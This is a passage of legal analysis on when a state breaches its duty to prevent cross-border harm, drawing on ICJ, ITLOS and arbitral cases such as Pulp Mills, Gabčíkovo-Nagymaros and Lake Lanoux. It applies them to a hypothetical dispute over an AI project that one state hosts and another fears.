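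Lawyers are not free to choose the wording of a duty where it would make a real difference. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must start from the ordinary meaning of the text, in its context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lists things that a state must not do. A 1925 protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, so a treaty that states could breach only by using them would have added little. The Convention against Torture forbids the transfer itself, because the sending state can no longer protect a person once he has gone. Under Article 2 of the European Convention, the law must protect everyone's right to life, and a duty that a state could breach only when somebody died would give the living very little protection. Article 18 of the convention on terrorist financing is directed at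 preparations. Article I of the Genocide Convention, by contrast, only commits states to prevent a named crime and lists no measures.

Purpose cannot explain all of these differences. Early action matters at least as much against genocide as against terrorist financing, yet only the duty to prevent genocide requires an event before it is breached. The answer therefore has to rest mostly on the text, which makes it more convincing for treaties than for custom. The two customary examples still have some support. The 1970 declaration uses the word "tolerate", and the rule's purpose is to stop a state's territory from becoming a base against its neighbours. In Corfu Channel the Court spoke of notifying and warning, and a warning is useful only before a ship reaches the mines.

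But in Corfu Channel, no treaty specified the wording of the duty. The Court had to formulate it after the explosions, when it already knew what had gone wrong. In a dispute over AI under customary law, A would probably say that its duty was to prevent serious harm to B, and B would say that A's duty was to supervise dangerous work. Each could find precedents for its version.

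## Whether care against cross-border harm can fail before harm occurs

Both A and B would cite the no-harm rule, a customary rule under which a state must use due diligence to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. They agree that the rule requires care, not success, as the Commission's "best efforts" commentary suggests. They disagree about whether a careless state breaches it before any harm occurs. If harm is the event that the state had to prevent, Article 14(3) means that the state is not yet in breach. If its duty was only to take care, it may already be in breach.

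### What the no-harm rule requires

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on states' climate change duties, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) traces the rule on preventing cross-border harm to Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel. In 1996 the Court recognised a general obligation to ensure that activities within a state's control respect the environment of other states. In 2010 it added that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities that cause significant damage to another state's environment. Apart from Corfu Channel, these authorities all concern the environment, so B would need a separate argument that the rule covers other kinds of harm.

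Under paragraph 274 of the opinion, the duty binds a state once there is a risk of significant harm, even if nobody has caused any harm yet. The Court measures a risk by its probability and severity together, and expects more care as either rises. A state needs suitable laws, procedures and enforcement, and it must look for scientific information about how serious the danger is. It may not disregard plausible signs of danger because the science is uncertain. Rich states with capable governments have to do more than poor ones.

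The International Law Commission had set out similar duties in its articles on the prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The Commission adopted them in 2001, in the same session as the ILC Articles, and neither set has become a treaty. They apply to activities that international law does not prohibit but that risk causing significant harm across a border through their physical consequences. Under Article 2, this risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof".

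Other articles in the set are more specific. A state must require prior authorisation for such activities and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm. If the assessment shows a risk, the state must notify the states likely to suffer the harm and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding on authorisation. It must also consult them about preventive measures if they ask. If the consultations fail, it may still authorise the activity, but it must take those states' interests into account.

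The Commission explains in its commentary that a state can incur responsibility for neglecting these duties even if the activity is not prohibited. For example, a government can breach its duty by never inspecting a mine, even if the mine is lawful. The neighbouring state could then demand inspections, but the breach alone would not entitle it to have the mine closed.

### The case for each date

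The wording of the rule supports the view that a breach requires harm, because a duty to prevent significant harm seems to require a state to prevent an event. The Commission apparently thought so too, since it illustrated Article 14(3) with Trail Smelter, the leading case on cross-border harm. The Bosnian judgment also supports this view, because the Court required an event there even though it called the duty one of conduct. There is also a practical worry that neighbours could constantly accuse each other of wrongful acts if every lapse were a breach. Every state exposes its neighbours to some danger through its factories, farms and roads, and some inspectors in every state neglect their work.

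This worry is exaggerated, because the duty applies only to a risk of *significant* harm. A careless bakery inspection would not put a state in breach on either view.

The argument for the earlier date is that A has promised only care. If it promised to look after a dam, it breaks that promise by neglecting the dam, whether or not the dam bursts. Pierre-Marie Dupuy took this view of duties of effort in general.

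A state that has promised to take care may not be in breach until harm occurs, because a rule can require both carelessness and harm for a breach, as it does on Sompong Sucharitkul's account.

Article 3 of the prevention articles is better support for the earlier date. It requires a state at least to minimise the risk. One can tell before any accident whether the state has done so, since an uninspected dam is more dangerous than it has to be. A would answer that the phrase about risk only covers harm that nobody can prevent entirely, and doesn't create another duty with its own date of breach. The text allows either reading, so court decisions matter more here than they did for duties with detailed treaty wording.

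### Two mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay, and a joint commission manages it under a 1975 treaty. Uruguay authorised two foreign companies, ENCE of Spain and Botnia of Finland, to build pulp mills on its side of the river. Argentina feared pollution and sued in May 2006. ENCE gave up its site later that year, but Botnia's mill, called Orion, started operating in November 2007.

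In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached several procedural duties. Uruguay had not informed the joint commission before issuing the mills' initial environmental authorisations, or sent Argentina full assessments before deciding that the projects were environmentally viable. It had also approved preliminary building work while the two governments were still negotiating. The companies had given the commission some information, but that did not discharge Uruguay's own duty to inform it.

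The ban on building ended with the negotiation period, so Uruguay could then build even while the case was before the Court. Argentina therefore had a right to early information and serious talks, but not a veto.

The part of the judgment on ENCE's mill is the most informative about the date of breach, because nobody built that mill on the planned site. The International Court of Justice still found that Uruguay should have informed the commission before authorising each of the mills. Uruguay could therefore breach this duty without any harm, and even without the activity that might have caused it. In paragraph 78, which Water Law Blog (2010) reproduces, the Court mentioned that a state might ignore the procedure and later abandon its project.

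The International Court of Justice (2010) found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, and by eleven to three that it had not breached its substantive ones. The Court examined oxygen, phosphorus, algae and several toxic substances in the river. The mill's discharges did not appear to have exceeded the limits since it opened. Argentina had the burden of proof, and the Court refused to shift it to Uruguay as a precaution.

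*World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) reports that the Court found, in a single sentence, "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence or that the discharges had harmed the river. The Court therefore treated carelessness and harm as separate things that Argentina had failed to prove. If a breach required harm, the Court would not have needed to mention care once it had found no conclusive evidence of harm. This slightly favours the earlier date, but the Court didn't have to choose, because Argentina had proved neither.

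The International Court of Justice granted only a declaration as a remedy for Uruguay's procedural breaches. It refused to order Uruguay to dismantle Orion because Uruguay had broken no substantive duty. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction between procedure and substance artificial and object that it prevented any further remedy. Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, two of the three dissenters on substance, thought compliance with procedure was an essential sign of whether a state had met its substantive duties.

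The dissenters have a good point where harm is hard to measure, since proper consultation might have produced the evidence that Argentina lacked. The objection about remedies is less convincing, because tearing down a mill that seemed to meet its limits would have gone much further than correcting a failure to consult.

Uruguay owed its duties to inform, notify and negotiate under the 1975 treaty, so that part of the judgment does not establish what custom requires. But the Court held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects before it goes ahead, if an industrial project may cause significant cross-border harm. It added that a state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence. If carelessness is enough to breach the no-harm rule, such a state has broken the rule before construction begins. The Court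 had an opportunity to say so in 2015.

### A road beside the San Juan

Costa Rica built a road on its side of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. More than 100 kilometres of it lay 5 to 100 metres from the river, according to Quimbee's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, and the work included clearing trees along the bank. Nicaragua complained that earth from the road was washing into the river.

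In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess a road, but no substantive environmental duty. The road carried a risk of significant harm, so Costa Rica should have studied its effects before it started building. It studied them only afterwards. Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency arising from a border dispute with Nicaragua, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse.

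The Court rejected the substantive claim because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. The road accounted for at most about 2 per cent of the sediment in the river.

This is the best authority for the later date. According to the 2010 judgment, a state that skips a required assessment has not exercised due diligence, and Costa Rica skipped one. If carelessness alone breached the duty to prevent harm, the Court should have found a substantive breach as well, whether or not the sediment caused harm. It found no substantive breach because harm was absent.

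However, the judgment does not settle the matter, because Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had *caused* significant harm, and the Court answered that complaint. The International Court of Justice (2015) describes the claim in the headnote as one about due diligence to prevent harm, but in the table of contents as one about the obligation not to cause harm. A state can breach an obligation not to cause harm only by causing harm. It is less clear that the same is true of a duty of due diligence, and the Court did not discuss the difference or mention Article 14(3) in this connection.

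Joan Donoghue, an American judge, wrote in a separate opinion that a state must exercise due diligence both when it plans an activity and while the activity is going on. In her view, a state that fails at either stage can be responsible even if the states at risk have suffered no material damage. This is the clearest statement by a judge in any of these cases that the duty can be breached before harm occurs. But she was writing only for herself, and the majority neither adopted nor rejected her view.

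In *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, Dugard, the judge chosen by Costa Rica, agreed that Costa Rica had failed to assess the road and that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. He wanted to keep the duty to assess independent of due diligence. Otherwise, he warned, a state could wait until the trial, point out that no harm had occurred, and argue that it had never needed to be careful. His warning is sound, because a court should judge a risk by what the state could have known when it made its plans. But this doesn't justify separating the duties, because a court can also judge due diligence by what the state could have known then.

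Both judges therefore allowed for complaints before harm occurred, but on different grounds. On Donoghue's view, Nicaragua could have complained on the first day of construction that Costa Rica was breaching its duty to prevent harm. On Dugard's, it could certainly have complained that Costa Rica had not made an assessment, without having to prove anything more.

*Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a short article by Jutta Brunnée for the European Society of International Law, takes a view closer to Donoghue's. Brunnée argues that a procedural failure can amount to a lack of due diligence and so violate the duty to prevent harm, and that a state can also breach the procedural duty independently. She had thought this was clear until she read the 2015 judgment and went back to the earlier cases. Her account makes sense of the duty but, as she recognises, does not match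 everything the Court has done.

### The duty to notify and consult

In its reasoning about the road, the International Court of Justice treated the duties to assess, notify and consult as a sequence. A state first considers whether there may be a risk of significant harm. If so, it makes a full assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it notifies the other state and consults it where that is necessary to decide on precautions. The awkward consequence was that, because Costa Rica had made no assessment, the Court saw no need to examine whether it should have notified Nicaragua.

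A state that never assesses the risk may thus avoid a finding that it should have warned its neighbour. Paul Reuter's 1978 proposal had a similar drawback, as it would have burdened careful states more than those that made no inquiries. Donoghue was also uneasy about making notification depend on the result of an assessment. A state that already knows of a serious danger should not need a formal study before it tells anyone. The neighbour loses little under the Court's approach when the state is in breach of the duty to assess anyway, but the neighbour may need the information much more than a finding of breach.

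In the same judgment, according to the American Society of International Law, the Court thought Nicaragua's programme of dredging the San Juan was too limited to create a risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to assess it or to notify or consult Costa Rica. In 2022, in the case between Chile and Bolivia over the waters of the Silala, the Court again linked the duty to notify and consult to a risk of significant harm. A neighbour therefore does not have to show that harm has occurred for these duties to apply, but it must show a risk of significant harm and not only that it is anxious.

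The 2025 opinion is more flexible. In paragraph 299, the Court requires notification and consultation where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and these steps are needed to decide how to prevent it. The paragraph does not say that a formal assessment must first confirm the risk. This probably leaves room for Donoghue's objection, though the Court cites its 2015 judgment and does not present this wording as a change.

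### Mining companies and their sponsors

A company that wants to explore or mine the deep seabed beyond national waters needs a state to sponsor it. In 2010 the International Seabed Authority, which regulates such mining, asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what a sponsoring state must do and when it is liable. Nauru had prompted the request because it was worried about what an accident would cost a small developing country. The Chamber replied in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

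The Chamber held that a sponsor must use due diligence to ensure that the company follows the rules. The sponsor must do its best to obtain compliance but need not guarantee it. It also has duties of its own, including to take precautions and to see that the company assesses the environmental impact of its work. The Chamber was not deciding a dispute about a particular mine, so it made no finding that any state had broken a procedural or substantive duty.

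On liability, the Chamber interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers damage caused by a state's failure to carry out its responsibilities. According to the ITLOS press release, liability requires both such a failure and damage that results from it. At first sight, this supports the later date.

But "liability" here means the consequences of a breach, and the Chamber regarded the requirement of damage as an exception to the general rule in customary law, which it said can make a state liable even if its failure causes no material damage. It relied on a 1990 arbitration between New Zealand and France. French agents had blown up the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, and France later broke an agreement to keep two of them on a Pacific island. New Zealand lost no money when the agents went home early, but France had still committed a wrong.

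The Chamber then considered a sponsor that fails in its duties when no damage occurs. It said that customary law determines the consequences of that "wrongful act", and so assumed that a careless sponsor has committed a wrong before the mine causes any damage.

This supports the earlier date more directly than anything in the 2010 or 2015 judgments. But the sponsor has to ensure that the *company* obeys the rules, so A could still argue that the event to be prevented is the company's disobedience, which may cause no damage. On that view, a sponsor with no inspectors is not in breach while its company happens to obey the rules. The Chamber did not address this possibility. Its reference to *Rainbow Warrior* does not resolve the point either, because France had promised to do something specific, and a state can breach such a promise without any event occurring.

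### The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

ITLOS returned to due diligence in its May 2024 advisory opinion, which a group of small island states had requested, on what the Convention requires of states in respect of climate change. BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that the Tribunal held that greenhouse gases absorbed by the sea are marine pollution and that states must take "all necessary measures" to reduce their emissions. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, states must make their best efforts but need not guarantee success. The Tribunal also set out duties to monitor and assess. Because it was answering a general question, it didn't decide whether any state had complied with its procedural or substantive duties.

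The Tribunal said that a state which fails to take the necessary measures would incur international responsibility, and it did not say that damage must also occur. But it was asked what states must do and said little about the consequences of a breach, so its silence about damage is weak evidence that responsibility can arise without it.

The point would usually matter less under the Convention itself, which defines pollution as putting substances or energy into the sea that harm it or are *likely* to harm it. If the duty is to prevent pollution, the event to be prevented can come before the harm, and a state might be in breach as soon as the substance enters the water. The Tribunal also read the general duty to protect the marine environment as covering "any type of harm or threat", as quoted by ClientEarth, an environmental law charity. None of this applies automatically to dangers on land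 or from software, because it comes from the law of the sea.

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion is the most important of these authorities here because the Court discussed customary law and state responsibility together. In paragraph 409 of the United Nations text, it said that a state does not incur responsibility merely because harm occurs. However, a state that does not exercise due diligence in its duty to prevent significant harm "commits an internationally wrongful act". The Court did not mention an event in that sentence. When it defined the duty in paragraph 135, it quoted its statement on reasonable efforts from the Bosnian case, but did not add the rule on timing from the next paragraph of that judgment.

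In paragraph 433 the Court said that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if the act does no harm. Causation matters only when a state claims reparation. Together, the two paragraphs support the view that carelessness is enough for a breach.

A would have three answers to this. First, the General Assembly had asked about states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate system, so the Court could take harm for granted. Second, in paragraph 429 the Court described the wrongful act as conduct "causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of an obligation. Third, paragraph 433 concerns damage, which is different from the event. The event could be harm to the climate system, while the damage is what a particular island state then suffers. On this reading, the Court meant only that an island state need not prove its own losses to establish a breach.

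The last of these answers is the most persuasive for the climate, where one can separate harm to a global system from losses in one country. It is much less persuasive in an ordinary border dispute. If a neglected dam in A floods a valley in B, the flood is both the harm A had to prevent and the damage B suffers. A court that says responsibility does not depend on harm would have difficulty explaining why A is not in breach until the flood occurs.

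Some participants in the proceedings had relied on Articles 14 and 15 of the ILC Articles to decide when a state breaches its climate duties. The Court declined to settle this, saying in paragraph 423 that the timing of a breach requires an assessment of the facts of each case, which was beyond the scope of the opinion. The two readings differ on this issue, which a sentence in paragraph 409 seems to resolve. Because the Court went on to leave the issue open, paragraph 409 can't count as a considered ruling on Article 14(3), but it is still good evidence of how the Court understands the duty.

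In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) rightly regards due diligence as central to both the treaty and the customary duties that the Court identified. But the treaties also contain duties that do not depend on due diligence. Under the Paris Agreement, for example, each party must prepare and communicate a national climate plan. The Court held that failing to do so is a breach, which can be established without measuring the effect on the climate.

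### How far the authorities go

A state can clearly breach its duty to assess even if no harm has occurred. The Court found such a breach in 2015 without proof of significant harm, and its 2025 opinion described procedural duties as distinct from the duty to take substantive measures. The 2010 judgment supports the same conclusion for duties to inform and notify, at least where a treaty imposes them. A state therefore could not defeat such a complaint by showing that no harm has occurred.

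For the duty to prevent harm itself, the recent authorities favour the earlier date, but not decisively. The Chamber's opinion of 2011 and paragraph 409 of the 2025 opinion both treat a lack of care as a wrongful act. Advisory opinions do not bind states, although courts usually follow them. The result in 2015, the Commission's use of Trail Smelter and the wording of Article 14(3) support the later date. No court in these cases found that a state had broken its duty to prevent harm through careless supervision alone, when it had made a proper assessment and no harm had followed.

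A court that preferred the earlier date would also have to explain whether and how Article 14(3) still applies. It could say that the no-harm rule requires a state to supervise dangerous activities whose possible harms nobody can list, rather than to prevent a "given event". Nikolai Ushakov's remark about embassies would support this, since he said that the events a host state ought to prevent could not be listed either. Or the court could say that there are two duties, one to take care and the other to prevent harm by taking care, and that Article 14(3) governs only the second. This would explain both Trail Smelter and paragraph 409. But it would make the second duty nearly redundant, because a state could hardly breach it without having already breached the first.

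The choice of date would also affect a court's jurisdiction. In the earlier example, A's regulators neglected the company in 2027, before A accepted the court's jurisdiction. Even if carelessness is enough for a breach, B could succeed if the neglect continued into 2028, because a state that continues to supervise badly continues to breach its duty. But if A had reformed its regulator in December 2027, B might lose under the earlier date, because the breach would have ended before A accepted jurisdiction.

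While an activity is still going on, the choice of date affects what B can demand. If the later date is correct, B has a legal right to a proper assessment, and perhaps to notification and consultation, and can complain of a breach if A refuses. If the earlier date is correct, B can also demand that A end its careless supervision by inspecting the site, enforcing its rules and imposing precautions. Under either date, B has no right to compensation if it has suffered no injury, and the activity is not automatically unlawful.

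B would still have to prove that the risk was significant and that A's care fell short of what A could reasonably do. The Court largely leaves the contents of an assessment to each state's own law, though they should reflect the project's size and likely effects. If A studies the danger competently, listens to B's objections and then authorises the project with sensible precautions, A has probably breached no obligation, even if B thinks the decision reckless.

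## Unfinished projects and preparation for a breach

Even if A supervises the company properly, B may object to the project itself, arguing that nobody should be building something that could later injure B. Roberto Ago dealt briefly with preparation in his seventh report to the International Law Commission, in 1978. He wrote in paragraph 26 that conceiving the idea of a wrongful act, or even arranging conditions that make it easier to carry out, is a step towards the breach, "but not its actual commission".

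Ago was writing about "instantaneous" acts, which end as soon as a state commits them, such as shooting down a foreign aircraft or kidnapping someone abroad. If an air force moves its guns into position on Monday and shoots down an airliner on Friday, the breach takes place on Friday. He wanted to fix the date of a breach that had happened, and he didn't discuss preparations that never lead to one. His remark is also compatible with treaties that forbid preparation itself, as the Biological Weapons Convention does by banning development. In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay broke its treaty by approving preliminary building work too early. The question is harder when the rule forbids only the final act.

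### A second dam on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros on 13 May 1989 and later abandoned it, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia, which had almost finished its own part, warned in October 1989 that it would build a substitute on its own territory. In 1990 a Bratislava engineering firm described seven alternatives, of which only Variant C did not need Hungary's cooperation.

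Variant C received its construction permit on 30 October 1991, and in November work began on a dam at Čunovo, where Czechoslovakia owned both banks. Hungary protested repeatedly and on 19 May 1992 gave notice that it was terminating the treaty. On 23 October 1992 Czechoslovakia began to close the riverbed, and by 27 October it had dammed the river with stones and concrete. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water then flowed into the canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power plant.

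After Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia took over the dispute and, with Hungary, brought it to the International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1997. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had committed a wrongful act by putting Variant C into operation, because Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project with shared benefits. It dated this wrong from the diversion in October 1992. In paragraph 79 it explained that until then Czechoslovakia had only carried out works on its own territory. Czechoslovakia could have abandoned them if the two governments had reached an agreement, and the works "did not therefore predetermine the final decision to be taken".

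The Court added that preparatory actions often come before a wrongful act and should not be confused with it. It cited the Commission's 1996 draft commentary on the duty to end a wrongful act.

Hungary, on the other hand, was in breach from 1989, when it stopped building works that the treaty obliged it to carry out.

The date mattered a great deal to Hungary. One of its five grounds for terminating the treaty was that Czechoslovakia had committed a material breach through Variant C. The Court held that the notice of May 1992 was premature, because Czechoslovakia had not yet breached the treaty. Hungary could point to a building site, and its neighbour had announced when it would dam the river and had refused to pause. None of this was enough. (The Court also held that Hungary had prejudiced its right to terminate by its own earlier breach.)

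### Preparation that fixes the outcome

The Court found by only nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to start Variant C in November 1991. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's president, voted against because he regarded the construction of Variant C as inseparable from its operation. The facts give his view some support. Czechoslovakia refused to suspend construction even temporarily in December 1991, and refused again the following spring. It is also hard to see why a state would build most of a dam without intending to close the river.

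The majority considered what Czechoslovakia could still do, regardless of what it was likely to do. In January 1992 it had offered to stop work if a committee of experts and a test operation confirmed that the ecological damage outweighed the benefits. In April its prime minister wrote that there was still time to settle the dispute before the damming. These offers may have been worth little, but the river was still flowing in its old bed. By 22 October, shortly before the damming, workers had already reinforced the riverbed and narrowed the main channel, and the Court did not say whether this still counted as preparation.

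The International Law Commission adopted the same test in its 2001 commentary on Article 14. Preparatory conduct is not itself a breach if it does not predetermine the final decision. Whether it does so depends on the facts and the primary rule, and the Commission thought no formula could settle this in advance. It explained that it meant the word "occurs" in Article 14(3) to cover these possibilities. B can therefore use the test when arguing about a duty to prevent, even though the Danube case concerned a state's own conduct.

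B needs the converse, that preparation is a breach if it predetermines the outcome. This does not follow logically, but the International Court of Justice came close to saying it. In paragraph 88 it held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed "in so far as it then confined itself" to works that did not predetermine its decision. The Court never had to decide what would have followed if the works had gone further.

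The test also needs some adjustment when the builder is a private company, because the company then makes the final decision. Even if the company is determined to finish, the outcome is not yet fixed if A can still prevent the event by withdrawing the company's licence or cutting off its electricity.

### Having the means to do harm

Spain had made a broader argument against France in the 1950s. Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water reaches Spain through the River Carol. France planned to raise the lake's capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and divert its water towards the River Ariège to generate electricity. A tunnel would return an equal quantity to the Carol before the river reached Spanish users. Spain objected that it would then depend on French goodwill for water that had previously flowed there naturally. It claimed that France legally needed Spain's consent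 to create the physical means of cutting off the water.

The Arbitral Tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) found for France and gave several reasons in paragraph 9. France had promised to return the water, and the law does not presume bad faith. Cutting off the Carol would also have damaged France's own farms along the river. The border treaties gave the two countries equal rights but did not require them to be equally powerful. If they had, they would also have had to ban military installations near the border.

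The arbitrators then observed that technology in general, not only in the use of water, had given people instruments they could use to break their promises as well as for the common good. But the risk of misuse had "so far" not led states to make possession of such instruments depend on the permission of those who might be threatened. The arbitrators found no rule in the treaty or in custom that prohibits a state "acting to safeguard its legitimate interests" from putting itself in a position to seriously injure a neighbour.

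This is probably the least helpful passage in the older cases for B, since it covers almost any technology that A might turn against it, but it is narrower than it first appears. Spain had not claimed that France was building the works to harm Spain, or clearly claimed that they carried an abnormal risk. In paragraph 6 the Arbitral Tribunal noted that nobody had alleged any risks beyond those of similar works all over the world. The award therefore deals with the deliberate misuse of an ordinary reservoir, and a project that might escape its builders' control would be a different case. The words "so far" also leave room for change. States have since agreed by treaty to restrict the possession of several kinds of weapon, although they did so because existing law did not forbid possession.

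Spain also failed to establish a right of veto. The Tribunal held that a state need not suspend its work just because a neighbour disputes its legality, but that a state that continues risks being held responsible later. It must still negotiate in good faith. Under paragraph 22 of the abridged edition of the award, *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), the upstream state must take the other state's interests into account and try to satisfy them as far as its own interests allow.

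### A bridge that might have to come down

A case about a Danish bridge showed the builder's risk more clearly. Denmark planned to bridge the Great Belt, one of the straits that connect the Baltic with the open sea, leaving a clearance of 65 metres over the main channel. Finnish shipyards built drill ships and oil rigs taller than that. In May 1991, Finland asked the Court to declare that the bridge *would be* incompatible with its right of passage, and to stop the obstructive work in the meantime.

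In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), the judges of the International Court of Justice, who by then included Ago, unanimously refused to order Denmark to stop the work. They relied on Denmark's assurance that nothing would physically block the channel before the end of 1994, when the case should have been over. They indicated that an order might have been justified if the channel was going to be blocked before the judgment.

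Finland had foreseen this answer and argued that completion was only the last step in a continuous process that was already harming its rights. Each finished part of the bridge would make the other parts harder to change, and the offers from construction firms were due to expire on 18 August. This argument describes large projects well and resembles Schwebel's later objection about the Danube. The International Court of Justice responded by warning Denmark, which had argued that removing or altering a finished bridge would be too onerous, so that Finland could at most receive money. The Court said it could not exclude in advance a ruling that the works must stop, or that Denmark must modify or dismantle them. It left Denmark to decide whether to delay or change its plans in view of that possibility. Denmark could not improve its legal position by building while the case was pending.

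In theory this protects the neighbour quite well, because the builder cannot rely on its own progress to defeat the claim, even if the project is lawful today. In practice, finishing the structure strengthens the builder's position. Finland and Denmark settled, with Denmark paying 90 million kroner, and the International Court of Justice's *Order Discontinuing the Proceedings in Case concerning Passage through the Great Belt* (1993) ended the case before any ruling on the right of passage. Denmark built the bridge with its 65 metres of clearance, and it still stands. On the Danube, the Court found in 1997 that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully, but said it could not ignore that the Gabčíkovo plant had been running for nearly five years. It told the parties to negotiate a joint regime, which could include the dam at Čunovo, and that dam also still stands.

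### Repudiating a treaty

B could argue that the breach occurred earlier because A has in effect renounced its obligations. Many legal systems allow this argument in contract law. In the 1853 English case *Hochster v. De la Tour*, a traveller hired a courier to start on 1 June, then told him on 11 May that he was no longer needed. The courier sued on 22 May, and the judges held that he did not have to wait until June.

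International law has a partial equivalent of the doctrine of anticipatory breach. Under Article 60(3) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach includes "a repudiation of the treaty not sanctioned by the present Convention". The International Law Commission observed in 2001 that such a repudiation could come before the time for performance, although it found no general doctrine of anticipatory breach. If A had promised by treaty to close down certain laboratories by 2030, and announced in 2027 that it no longer considered itself bound, B could treat the announcement as a material breach without waiting until 2030.

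But a state that prepares for a breach has usually not repudiated the treaty. A state repudiates a treaty when it rejects it, through words or through conduct that has no other reasonable meaning. Czechoslovakia insisted throughout that the 1977 treaty was in force, and it defended Variant C as a way of carrying it out. A state secretly preparing a breach has even more reason to say it is committed to the treaty. Preparation might amount to repudiation in an extreme case, for instance if A demolished the only plant where it could destroy the chemicals it had promised to destroy. Ordinary building work is much more ambiguous.

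Even when B can prove repudiation, it is also of limited use. Repudiation applies only to treaties, so it does not help with the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm. Article 60 gives B a right to suspend or terminate the treaty, but if B wants A to keep its promise to restrain a dangerous project, terminating the treaty would release A from that promise.

### Threats of force

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, states must not threaten or use force against other states. A state can therefore breach the Charter by making a threat, before it uses any force. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered a drilling rig licensed by Guyana to leave a disputed part of the sea within twelve hours or face the consequences. The rig left and nobody used force, but an arbitral tribunal held in 2007 that Suriname had unlawfully threatened to use it.

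In that case, those aboard the patrol boats told the crew what to do and implied what would happen if they refused. Arming oneself is not normally a threat in this sense. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the Court said that international law limits a state's armaments only by rules the state has accepted. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, it declined to treat possession alone as an unlawful threat. It accepted that possession might show a readiness to use the weapons, but said this would be a threat under Article 2(4) only if the use envisaged would itself be unlawful.

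If A's leaders announced that they would use a new system to disable B's air defences unless B gave up some territory, the announcement would probably breach Article 2(4) even if the system was unfinished. A government that simply keeps building has made no such demand. If it builds in secret, it is hard to say that it has threatened anyone, however dangerous its plans are. The rule also concerns force by a state, usually understood as armed force, so it does not cover the risk of an accident in a private project.

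The history of the Genocide Convention suggests that the ban on threats does not reflect a wider principle against dangerous preparation. In 1947 the UN Secretariat proposed making preparatory acts punishable, including research into methods of genocide and the manufacture of materials for it. States left these acts out of the final text, though they kept conspiracy, incitement and attempt. Since states would not include preparation even for genocide, it is difficult to infer a general ban on preparation from a Charter article that mentions only threats and force.

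### Where the comparison with a dam fails

The rule in the Danube case works well because there were two distinct stages. Czechoslovakia built for almost a year, then closed the river in a few days. It could have stopped before the closure, and afterwards it could still have let the water back into the old bed. Some projects allow only one of these options, or neither.

The Danish bridge would obstruct tall rigs as soon as the builders finished the relevant part, with no separate decision to put it into operation. Under Article 14, any breach could still be dated to the day rigs could no longer pass. The lack of a separate decision made it more important for Finland to get a ruling before that day, but Denmark could still have altered the bridge afterwards.

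Other projects have a separate final step that nobody can reverse. Suppose a laboratory breeds insects with an altered gene that would spread through the wild population. It can keep them in cages for years before releasing them. If a rule forbids only the release, the breach occurs on the day of release, even though it is then too late to recall the insects. The fact that the release is irreversible does not by itself make the breach occur earlier, but it does affect how urgently a court should intervene and how much care the state owes beforehand.

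The comparison is weakest when a project lacks both features. If a device starts automatically when its last component is fitted, and nobody can then switch it off, the last human decision is about construction. If A knowingly lets the builders pass the point after which nobody can stop the result, B has a good argument that the breach has already begun. The same would be true if A's engineers opened the gates of a reservoir at noon and the flood could not reach B until six. It would be strange to say that A was still only preparing during those six hours. A could rely on the words "occurs when the event occurs", but B could answer that the Commission, in its commentary, reads "occurs" together with the test of predetermination.

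This argument does not extend to a project that is merely risky. If researchers are making an organism that has a one in twenty chance of escaping before they finish, they have not predetermined its escape by starting work. Yet a neighbour might reasonably fear that chance more than the certain loss of some river water, particularly if an escape would kill many people and nobody could contain it. The test from the Danube case is whether the state can still choose another outcome. The size of the harm is irrelevant to it, and probability matters only when it approaches certainty. For such a risk, B would have to rely on the duties of care that apply before harm occurs, or on a treaty that forbids the dangerous work itself.

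## Whether an unfinished AI project is already a breach

To call the company's project unlawful before it harms anyone, B would have to argue as follows:

1. A owes B a duty that covers harm from AI systems built on A's territory.
2. A can breach that duty before any harm occurs.
3. A's supervision of this project falls short of the care that the duty requires.
4. A is therefore in breach now.
5. The project itself is therefore unlawful.

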